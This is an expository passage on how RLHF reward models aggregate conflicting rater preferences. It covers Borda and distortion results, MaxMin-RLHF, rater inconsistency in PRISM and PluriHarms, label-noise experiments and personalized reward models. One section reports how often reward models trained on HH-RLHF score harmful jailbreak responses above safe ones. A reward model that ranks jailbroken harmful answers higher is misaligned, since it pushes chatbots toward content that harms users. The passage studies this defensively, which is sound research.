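The reward model now puts B about 0.3 ahead of A, although most raters prefer A to either alternative and nobody has changed their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting. It happens because the rule replaces each rater's values with ranks. The 60% rank A one place above B, while the 40% rank B two places above A, with C in between. The Borda count therefore reflects some of the strength of raters' preferences, but only because C happened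 to be included.

Merging the votes before training would reverse the result. In the majority labels, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A has the most wins. In Cheng and colleagues' model, where all raters shared the same underlying preferences, majority labels exaggerated the rewards but kept the ranking. When raters have opposed tastes, however, merging can determine which answer comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that RLHF respects head-to-head winners if each pair has only one label. The proof covers only the labels collected, though, and a single rater drawn at random would put B above A 40% of the time.

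The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equally common types of user disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the opponents in comparisons. Raising its share to 4% changes the winner, even with unlimited data. The researchers also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found 306 where changing the sampling could alter the ranking of options. They estimated each political group's rewards from its answers, so this is evidence that rankings could be fragile, not a count of errors in real reward models.

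Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely rank B below C, B's average falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which lying never helps. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's ranking decides the outcome.

Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, except for some unusual distributions, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their mean value if people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The example of A and B violates this condition because opinions of B vary much more than opinions of A.

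### Helpfulness mixed with harmlessness

To test the idea on real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves receives no information about which criterion the rater used.

The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher, and helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores agreed with the raters' preferences on harmless prompts.

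| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

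The last four rows show distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each response. Predicting a spread helped only when combined with a cautious rule that ranks each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. A harmful but helpful response has a wide spread, so it ranks lower under this rule.

The models' outputs also showed that the data were mixed. The mean-and-variance model attributed 0.89 of the variation to the responses themselves for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but 0.53 for both together. Detecting a mixed dataset is easier than identifying the individual pairs that divide people, a task on which the same kind of model did little better than chance on MultiPref.

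The hidden context here was the question rather than the rater's taste, and caution suits that case because a harmful response is bad for everyone. If the hidden context were taste, the same rule would rank a joke that half of users love below an answer nobody feels strongly about. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

### What one choice per rater can't reveal

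Anthropic had recorded which question each rater answered. Without such a record, a 60% vote share has several possible explanations.

| Population | Choose A | Two people choose differently | One person repeats their choice | Pick "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 60% | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 48% | 100% | 0% |
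| 20% always pick A, 80% don't care and toss a coin | 60% | 48% | 60% | 80% |

In the first population, a rater gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The disagreement is all noise, so a developer can safely average it out. In the second population, the disagreement comes entirely from raters' different preferences. If the dataset records only one anonymous choice per rater, it looks the same for every population in the table, no matter how many raters it includes.

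Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this in general, without assuming Bradley–Terry. No test based only on single anonymous choices can reliably tell such populations apart. Asking the same person twice reveals the lasting part of disagreement:

lasting disagreement = P(two people choose differently) − P(one person chooses differently the second time)

This is 0 in the first population, 0.48 in the second and 0.08 in the third, where it reflects the difference between people who care and people who don't. Offering a "no preference" button shows how many people are indifferent, which repeats alone can't show. The formula needs two independent judgments, so the memory problem described earlier applies to it too.

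Measuring this for each comparison would be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 single choices per comparison, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and up to 64 answers with a "no preference" option. A developer who only wants the average over a dataset could spread a modest number of repeats across many comparisons.

Predicting the vote share more accurately doesn't help distinguish the rows of the table, because a perfect prediction of 60% would fit all of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, found that a language model learned vote shares more accurately from 50,000 comparisons with one label each than from 5,000 with ten. The training methods also differed, and another language model playing random characters supplied the labels, but the result agrees with the theory that single labels are enough for learning vote shares.

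### Training for the worst-off group

If the disagreement is taste, a developer who must give everyone the same model has to decide whose taste counts. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with what they call an impossibility result. They divide raters into groups and compare two language models, one trained on everybody's choices and one trained only for a particular group. The alignment gap is how much reward, after the usual penalty, the group loses by getting the shared model. They give the bound

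gap ≥ [λ / (64β²L)] × ε(1 − η) / D²

η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how much its choices differ from other groups', and β is again the strength of the penalty. The remaining terms describe the reward model's features and the training objective. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Its outline squares the mismatch between the rewards, which would give ε²(1 − η)² instead of ε(1 − η). The conclusion that small groups with unusual preferences lose the most is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the loss in the formula.

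"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The benchmark is a model made for one group, and no single model, including the one the researchers propose as a remedy, can be ideal for groups that want opposite things.

The remedy begins by sorting raters into groups, each with its own reward model. This alternates between assigning each rater to the model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on its raters' choices, until the groups stop changing. The language model then trains on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. This method requires several choices from each rater and a record of who made them.

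Chakraborty and colleagues tested the reward models on two groups of raters, simulated by GPT-4 with different instructions for each group. A single reward model fit the smaller group's preferences less well as that group's share of the raters fell.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
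| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Below 50%, the reward model contradicts the minority's preferences more often than it matches them. A language model trained on the 10-to-1 reward beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min version beat it 57.5% and 60% of the time, respectively. With only 50 test prompts, each of these rates has a margin of error of about 14 points. The sorting step put every simulated rater in the right group, but the researchers had set the number of groups to two, and real preferences rarely divide into such clear groups.

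Max-min can also give surprising results. In the example of A and B, the chatbot would give A 91% of the time, because the minority values each B so highly that it needs very few of them to match the majority's average. Both groups would get an average value of 0.91, whereas always giving B would yield an overall mean of 4.0.

### The case for an average

Shirali and colleagues object to max-min because choices reveal only differences in reward. If we add 5 to all of the majority's rewards, nobody's choices change, but max-min now gives A only 45% of the time. A mean doesn't have this problem, since the extra points raise A and B equally. They proved that, under weak conditions, a weighted average is the only way to combine rewards so that the ranking never depends on such arbitrary constants. Equal weights are the natural default because unequal weights would count some people more than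 others.

They give two reasons for wanting one shared model. A developer may not know what type of user is asking, and on matters of truth or safety a common answer may matter more than individual taste. They also acknowledge that choosing the weights is a political question, and that a policymaker might favor disadvantaged people.

This is a good argument against max-min with unanchored rewards, but a developer could answer it by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, which removes the constant. The argument also doesn't show that the groups' reward scales are comparable, because multiplying one group's rewards by ten still changes the average. Shirali and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the same choice formula applies to everyone.

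An average can favor answers that many people dislike. In one example, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third reverse the values for long and short, and the rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. The mean value is 1.33 for both long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but standard training ranks medium first. The researchers call this "mediocrity promotion". The effect is small here, since medium beats each alternative in only 50.3% of comparisons. Giving everyone medium summaries also means that no user gets one they value at 0.

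### How much average value can be lost?

Distortion measures how far a method, such as standard training, can fall short of the highest average value. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it as the best achievable average divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 could lose half of the possible value.

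Their model gives each user a value between 0 and 1 for every response. Users choose by Bradley–Terry with a shared consistency c, so a user prefers x to y with probability σ(c × (value of x − value of y)). With one comparison per user, they proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^−c) / (1 − e^−c)

even with infinitely many users. The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. With c = 5, about 2.5% of users could value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The few who care choose the special response almost every time, and the many who hardly care choose against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair splits 50–50 and nobody can tell which response is special. Yet its average value is 0.0247, and the others' is 0.0098.

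| c | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

More consistent raters make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. The Borda column applies to RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable factor. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowered that limit to twice the factor, an improvement when c is above about 3.8.

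With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with c. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. The rewards of two other responses then depend mainly on how each compares with the rare one, and the better of the two can get the lower reward. Developers usually compare responses that their models do give, and the researchers leave open how large the distortion can be in that case.

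Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, always achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mix of responses that no other allowed mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. But this guarantee doesn't ensure a good result for every population. If 60% of raters always choose A, Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, as Borda does, and the average value is 0.6 instead of 4.0.

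### Recovering the average

To do better, developers need either assumptions about how tastes vary or more choices from each person. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the first route. It shows that, when differences between responses follow a normal distribution, standard training weights each rater's preferences by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the rater's chance of picking the first response. Someone who splits 50–50 gets a weight of 0.25 and someone who splits 95–5 gets about 0.05, so raters with stronger preferences get less weight. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by more, and A wins the vote no matter how strongly the 30% prefer B.

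The proposed remedy trains the reward model to predict as many choices correctly as possible, regardless of the size of the majority. If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, most people choose the response with the higher average value, so this recovers the right ranking. On simulated people modeled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preference from 12% to 8%, even though the tastes weren't required to be symmetric. It can't help with the 70/30 example, where the majority prefers the response with the lower average value.

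Shirali and colleagues use two choices from the same person. If d is the average difference in reward and V is its variance across people, then

vote share ≈ σ(d) + ½σ″(d)V

Standard training leaves out the second term. Including this term improves the approximation but doesn't make it exact. It requires V, which can be estimated from pairs of choices by the same person but not from single anonymous choices. If the minority in the 70/30 example prefers B by 3, the mean difference favors B by 0.2, but the correction at its theoretical strength is too weak to change the winner from A to B.

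They also found an exact method for DPO, which trains the language model directly on choices. It needs one rater of every type for each comparison, with the types equally common, and uses only the comparisons on which all of them agree. Under Bradley–Terry,

log [P(all choose A) / P(all choose B)] = sum of the raters' differences in reward

so unanimous votes contain the average that majority votes lose. They are also very rare. Ten people in the 70/30 proportions would agree about once in 10,000 comparisons, favoring B by about seven to one. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any exact loss of this kind must discard every comparison with disagreement. In a test with simulated tastes for length, the method raised the trained model's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed,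 and the comparison ignores the cost of those labels. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider asking each person about the same pair d times. Simply averaging each person's best-fitting reward can take a number of repeats proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the smallest difference in average value to detect. A better estimate for someone who picks A in W of d choices is

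(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

with an empty sum counting as 0. For one choice this is +1 or −1, which is ordinary vote counting. Its average gets closer to the true difference in reward as d grows. In the 70/30 example it favors A by 0.05 with one choice per person and still favors A by 0.01 with seven. With eight, B finally comes out ahead.

The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, and Aiyer and Shao proved that no method can improve on that. They also devised a version that asks most people a few times and a few people many times, which keeps the average number of repeats per person constant. Even this may be hard to arrange. For example, Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, averaged fewer than three votes per user in early 2024, and those votes were spread over different prompts.

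A developer who knows something about each user can avoid part of the conflict. If the chatbot gave each user whichever of A and B they prefer, the average value in the first example would be 4.6, higher than either answer achieves alone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per user and varies its responses by group, even when groups overlap. The method extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group at once.

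They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person for training and other ratings to measure the result. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The gain depends on group members having similar tastes. If group membership is unrelated to taste, the worst case is no better than with a single policy.

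## PRISM and PluriHarms: when the same rater answers differently

Giving each person or group a different answer helps only if their preferences last. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings reflect no lasting preference, because raters often have no opinion or form one on the spot. They searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had scored the same or similar text more than once. The same person's scores often differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale.

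### The two datasets

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers to each later message for the participant to score.

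Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider takes more thought than a simple choice and adds some noise to each person's scores. They doubt that a single model could satisfy everyone, because people in their American sample would pick the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three random others. Differences in taste would keep that figure low, but so would people scoring the same answer differently from one conversation to the next.

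For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 Americans rate 150 requests to a chatbot for harm, from 0 to 100. They rated only the requests, not the chatbot's answers. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 original requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range, with no more than two based on the same original. Nobody rated the same request twice, so checking a rater's consistency means comparing their ratings of similar requests.

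### How often scores differed

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of texts that had similar meanings and were scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%). In one PRISM example, someone wrote "Hello" and a model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100.

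Most differences were less dramatic, and a 15-point cutoff counts a lot of ordinary noise as inconsistency. The researchers chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters. If those differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, 32% will exceed one standard deviation, however careful the raters are. For example, a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 30 and a repeat correlation of 0.875 is more consistent than the face raters in the earlier studies. This rater's noise variance is 900 × 0.125 = 112.5, so the difference between two ratings has a variance of 225 and a standard deviation of 15. About a third of the rater's repeat ratings would still count as inconsistent.

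Also, only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs were repeats with identical answers. In nearly all the others, the person scored two different answers to the same message, and a gap of 15 points may just mean that they liked one better. An appendix reports a much higher rate, 55% of 43,933 pairs, but this set probably includes many different answers to the same message. PRISM participants saw about 67,000 pairs of answers side by side, and their task was to tell those answers apart.

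The PluriHarms total has a similar problem. The similar requests formed seven pairs, and in four of these Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate one request as more harmful. In 106 of the 240 cases with a large difference, the rater had rated that request as more harmful. A later analysis in the same paper counts those 106 cases as consistent. It counts a rater as inconsistent only if their ratings of two equivalent requests differ by more than 30 points, or if they rate the request expected to be less harmful more than 15 points higher.

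| Subject of the two requests | Expected result | Mean ratings | Inconsistent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | equal | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | equal | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | equal | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Gaining children's trust online | under-12s worse than ages 14–16 | 85.9 and 79.5 | 3% |
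| Student records | personal details worse than grades | 51.1 and 28.4 | 7% |
| Children's cruelty to a cat | more graphic version worse | 74.2 and 68.2 | 10% |
| Objects used for self-injury | version with no stated safety purpose worse | 68.4 and 63.1 | 11% |

By this stricter count, 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) were inconsistent. This figure still depends on one researcher's view of which requests mean the same thing. One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0, a gap that a subtle difference in meaning can hardly justify. But the raters as a group put them 15 points apart, so many people evidently thought one was worse. If both came from the same original, the language model had instructions to make one more harmful than the other.

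### Four categories of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories, each with its own warning sign and remedy. They applied the categories to the 44 PRISM pairs in which the message, the answer and the model were identical.

| Category | How it arises | Sign | Proposed treatment | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Scores change over time | Exclude or give less weight | 57% |
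| Preference built on the spot | The rater judges by whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording | Improve the question | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or the answer | Scores make no sense | Fix the task or screen raters | 9% |
| Genuine preference | The rater has real values or tastes | Scores stay stable across times and wordings | Use for training | 2% |

Political scientists call answers from people with no real opinion "non-attitudes," an idea that goes back to Converse's survey research. The researchers put the greeting's scores in this category because they could think of no preference that would lead someone to score it 10 one time and 100 another.

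Psychologists who study decisions call preferences that people build on the spot "constructed preferences". People may choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher rating, and they decide differently when they hear "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". One explanation is that people have several considerations in mind and answer based on whichever is most prominent at the time. A PRISM participant rated a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, first at 87 and then at 54. Such a reply might seem balanced when a rater is thinking about fairness and evasive when the rater wants a straight answer.

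In one of the cases labeled artifacts, the model had only repeated the user's message. The rater scored this reply 47 and 1, and probably hadn't read it properly when they gave it 47. In the single case labeled genuine, a participant gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that people who lead insurrections can't be good. The researchers concluded that this person had a real but unsettled view.

The shares in the table don't measure how common each category is, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They selected their 44 cases because the scores differed, which excludes most genuine preferences. Suppose 900 of 1,000 repeated ratings reflect genuine preferences and 100 reflect no attitude. If 2% of the genuine preferences and 60% of the non-attitudes change by 15 points, the selected cases will include 18 genuine preferences and 60 non-attitudes. Non-attitudes would make up 77% of the selected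 cases but 10% of all ratings.

The researchers also assigned the categories largely by reading the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the category of no real attitude, and none of the cases about opinions, values or creative tasks. They had used the type of content to decide whether a preference was plausible, yet they see this pattern as support for their categories. They also didn't apply the signs in the table. All 44 cases involved identical wording, so these cases can't show whether a rater was sensitive to wording.

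Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, also classify disagreement by the type of task. They treat it as noise when people count words and as useful information when people draw on their own beliefs, though they warn that subjective tasks contain errors too. Ghafouri and colleagues would suspect that many of those subjective answers are constructed preferences. Asking the same person again, first in the same words and then in different words, could settle whether they are, which the type of task alone can't do.

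### Identical answers on the same screen

In some of the 44 cases, the participant may have rated two identical answers side by side, rather than the same answer on two occasions. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model together, and the two could be identical. In one case, a reply to someone thanking the model for investment advice received scores of 100 and 50. The participant probably didn't write the same thank-you message in two conversations, so the two copies probably appeared together. Someone who sees two copies of an answer may think they are supposed to prefer one.

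The participant may also have moved only one slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

In each conversation, participants scored each opening answer with up to three others in view. The same plain greeting might get 100 beside three poor answers and 10 beside three better ones. Its score would then depend on the other answers, but the participant could still have a stable preference about which greeting is best. A fairer test would show a participant the same set of answers again and check whether the ranking changed.

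### What averaging does to each category

A non-attitude is occasion noise in the five-part account of a rating. Ghafouri and colleagues say that merging such ratings can't recover a true preference because none exists. But as with the random patterns in the Princeton study, averaging loses little, because two greetings that nobody cares about should get about the same average score. Collecting non-attitudes wastes money and makes small panels unreliable, but it biases the mean only if indifferent raters share a habit, such as picking the longer answer.

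Wording can cause errors that averaging doesn't remove. If every rater reads the same version of a request and the wording affects them all in the same way, the analysis counts that effect as part of their shared preference. Adding raters only makes the estimate of it more precise. The 15-point gap between the reactor requests would remain with 10,000 raters, whether it reflects a real difference in harm or only more alarming vocabulary. A developer has to vary the wording to find such effects, because repeating the same question won't reveal them.

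### When raters read "helpful" differently

Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If a user writes that their dog has died, the first might prefer an answer explaining how to arrange a cremation and the second an answer offering sympathy. Each would probably choose the same answer next week, so their disagreement would count as personal taste, even if all three would want sympathy in that situation. The same is true of any misreading that a rater repeats.

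Psychologists look for such differences by analyzing differential item functioning. They find people from different groups who give similar ratings overall, then check whether one group rates particular items higher. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this method, along with interviews about how raters understood the question. They also suggest asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written. If two people agree on all of these qualities but disagree about helpfulness, they either understand the word differently or weigh the qualities differently, and an interview can help tell which.

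This affects the choice of remedy. A personal reward model could learn to predict that a rater calls informative answers helpful, but it would serve that person badly if they would have preferred sympathy. Clearer instructions would fix the mistake for everyone.

### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the average. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater who had scored at least five requests on a theme, they calculated

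inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of that rater's scores drawn at random

Raters in the more consistent half scored harm 13.2 points higher on average. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive and doesn't simply add noise around the same mean.

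But this ratio measures how similar a person's scores are for different requests on one theme, not how similar they are when the person rates the same request again. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and serious requests, which a careful rater should score differently. Someone who gives 90 to every request about privacy will look perfectly consistent on that theme.

Strict raters also have less room to vary near the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's usual variance doesn't fully correct for this, as an example with ten requests shows.

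| | Five requests on a serious theme | Five other requests | Ratio for the serious theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.20 |
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.03 |

The strict rater adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100. Both raters could repeat their own scores exactly next month, yet the lenient one appears far less consistent. The bottom of the scale has the opposite effect on themes that most people consider harmless, so the overall bias depends on the mix of requests. Repeat ratings would help show whether the lenient raters were careless.

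### What filtering removes

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority label, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of requests, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

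Some of these labels would change even if the filter had nothing to do with consistency, because keeping a group whose scores are 13 points higher will raise average scores that were just below 50 above that threshold. Filtering this way may remove careless answers, but it may also remove people who sincerely believe that fewer requests are harmful. Comparing consistent and inconsistent raters who are equally lenient would help separate the two effects.

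The filter doesn't seem to disproportionately affect any particular demographic group. Li and colleagues found that men and more educated or liberal raters gave somewhat lower harm scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio. A lenient viewpoint can still disappear from the data even if the people who hold it don't belong to the same demographic group.

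Li and colleagues also provide evidence that raters' scores aren't mostly noise. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the group's mean ratings instead. Independent noise in the first 100 ratings couldn't have produced this gain, but it's hard to say how much of it came from personal taste. Knowing that someone tends to give high scores improves predictions even if the model learns nothing about which requests concern them.

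### The researchers' replies

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that their raters were inattentive by saying that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters gave sensible scores to clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests. This makes widespread random clicking unlikely, but a person can pass such checks and still slip occasionally. If raters slipped on 2% of requests, about 4% of the pairs, or 27 of the 673, would contain a slip. These slips could explain up to about a third of the 78 inconsistent pairs, including those with the largest differences.

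They also surveyed 15 people about two pairs of reworded requests. The average harm score changed significantly for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other. Such a small survey can show that wording sometimes matters, but it can't show how often.

Another objection is that human ratings must be good enough because chatbots trained on them work well. The researchers accept that the faults may be harmless in ordinary use, but suggest that the tests of these chatbots may have the same faults as the training data, which would make good results less reassuring. They haven't tested whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model, and call this "an open empirical question".

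### Unstable labels and reward models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) comes closer to testing the effect on training. Wu randomly reversed winners and losers in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset described earlier, and then trained reward models on it. The average reward gap of a small model halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and that of a larger model halved at about 33%. With 10% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

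Bradley–Terry training should behave roughly this way. If 95% of people prefer an answer, the ideal reward gap is 2.94. Reversing 16% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 81% and the gap to 1.42, but the same answer still gets the higher reward. Smaller gaps are therefore a reasonable response to less reliable labels. But when Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers, the chosen answers still got worse as the share of wrong labels rose.

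Errors on close comparisons did the most damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Raters are probably least consistent on close pairs, but this experiment probably exaggerates the harm from indecision. It reversed every label in the group, whereas someone who can't decide would pick each answer about half the time.

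Wu also had 50 human raters choose between two chatbot answers and then explain their choice on another page. In a fifth of the trials, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The raters failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

This suggests that many raters had weak preferences or remembered little of what they had read. It doesn't show that they would have chosen differently a second time, because nobody asked them to compare the two answers again. Some participants who hadn't reported the swap still gave explanations that matched their original choice. In ordinary data collection, a developer would store the original choice, so failure to notice a swap wouldn't by itself make the label wrong.

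### Repeat ratings are rare

Few studies of language data would allow a better test of whether raters are consistent. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed the field and found that researchers often report how well raters agree with one another but rarely how consistent each rater is. In their experiments on four language tasks, people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

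That figure can have different causes. With two options, about 25% of repeated answers would differ if raters had a firm view on every item but chose the wrong option 15% of the time. The same would happen if they had firm views on half of the items and answered the rest at random. More repeats would distinguish the two cases, because the changes would be spread across all the items in the first and confined to half of them in the second.

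Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a project that costs $5,000. A gap of 20 items is short, given that some participants in the memory study described earlier could recall an answer after 127 questions. Repeating the items in a later session, which the researchers recommend where possible, would make the second judgment more independent.

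They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to estimate the average consistency of a large group but not to judge individuals. A person who repeats 75% of their choices on average could easily repeat anywhere from 55% to 95% in a test of 20, so a developer who dropped everyone below 70% would remove many ordinary raters by chance.

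## Reward models for individual raters: how much taste can be predicted

A pooled reward model learns from everyone's choices without knowing who made them. If 60% of people always choose answer A and the rest always choose B, as in an earlier example, it can predict at most 60% of their choices, while a perfect personal reward model would predict all of them. If the same split is all noise, neither model can do better than 60%. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare the two with a simple game, in which the possible gain is

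E[max(p, 1 − p)] − max(E[p], 1 − E[p])

where p is one person's probability of choosing A and E is the average over people. The gain is zero unless some people lean toward A and others toward B.

In tests on real people, personal reward models have mostly gained two percentage points or less over a pooled model. One of the most careful tests found no gain.

### Telling a model who is rating

The simplest approach gives each rater a separate output. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained a classifier with main layers shared by all raters and a small final layer to predict each rater's labels. On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotions, the majority vote of these predictions did at least as well as a classifier trained on majority labels. The HateXplain classifier with 106 annotator outputs, described earlier, has the same design. The weakness of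 this design is that each output learns from only one rater's labels, and a new rater has no output.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) represents each rater by a learned vector (a list of numbers) and demographic details. A developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the model predicts how each juror would rate a comment. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of classifications changed. The aim was to make developers state whose views count, so the method still combines the predicted ratings into one verdict for everyone.

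Reward modelers have mostly used two other approaches. One learns a few dimensions on which answers differ and gives each person a weight for each dimension. The other infers a person's vector from their past choices.

### Length and caution

The version with weights is called low-rank. If we wrote everyone's rewards in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each answer, a few numbers per person and a few per answer would be enough to fill it in. The reward for rater u is

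r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y) = w_u1 f₁(x, y) + w_u2 f₂(x, y) + …

where f measures the answer on each dimension and w_u says how much the rater likes or dislikes that dimension.

Suppose the dimensions are length and caution. Answer A scores 2 for length and 1 for caution, and answer B scores 1 and 3.

| Rater | Weight on length | Weight on caution | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of choosing A |
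|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 82% |
| Carla | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Dev | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Average weights | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 46% |

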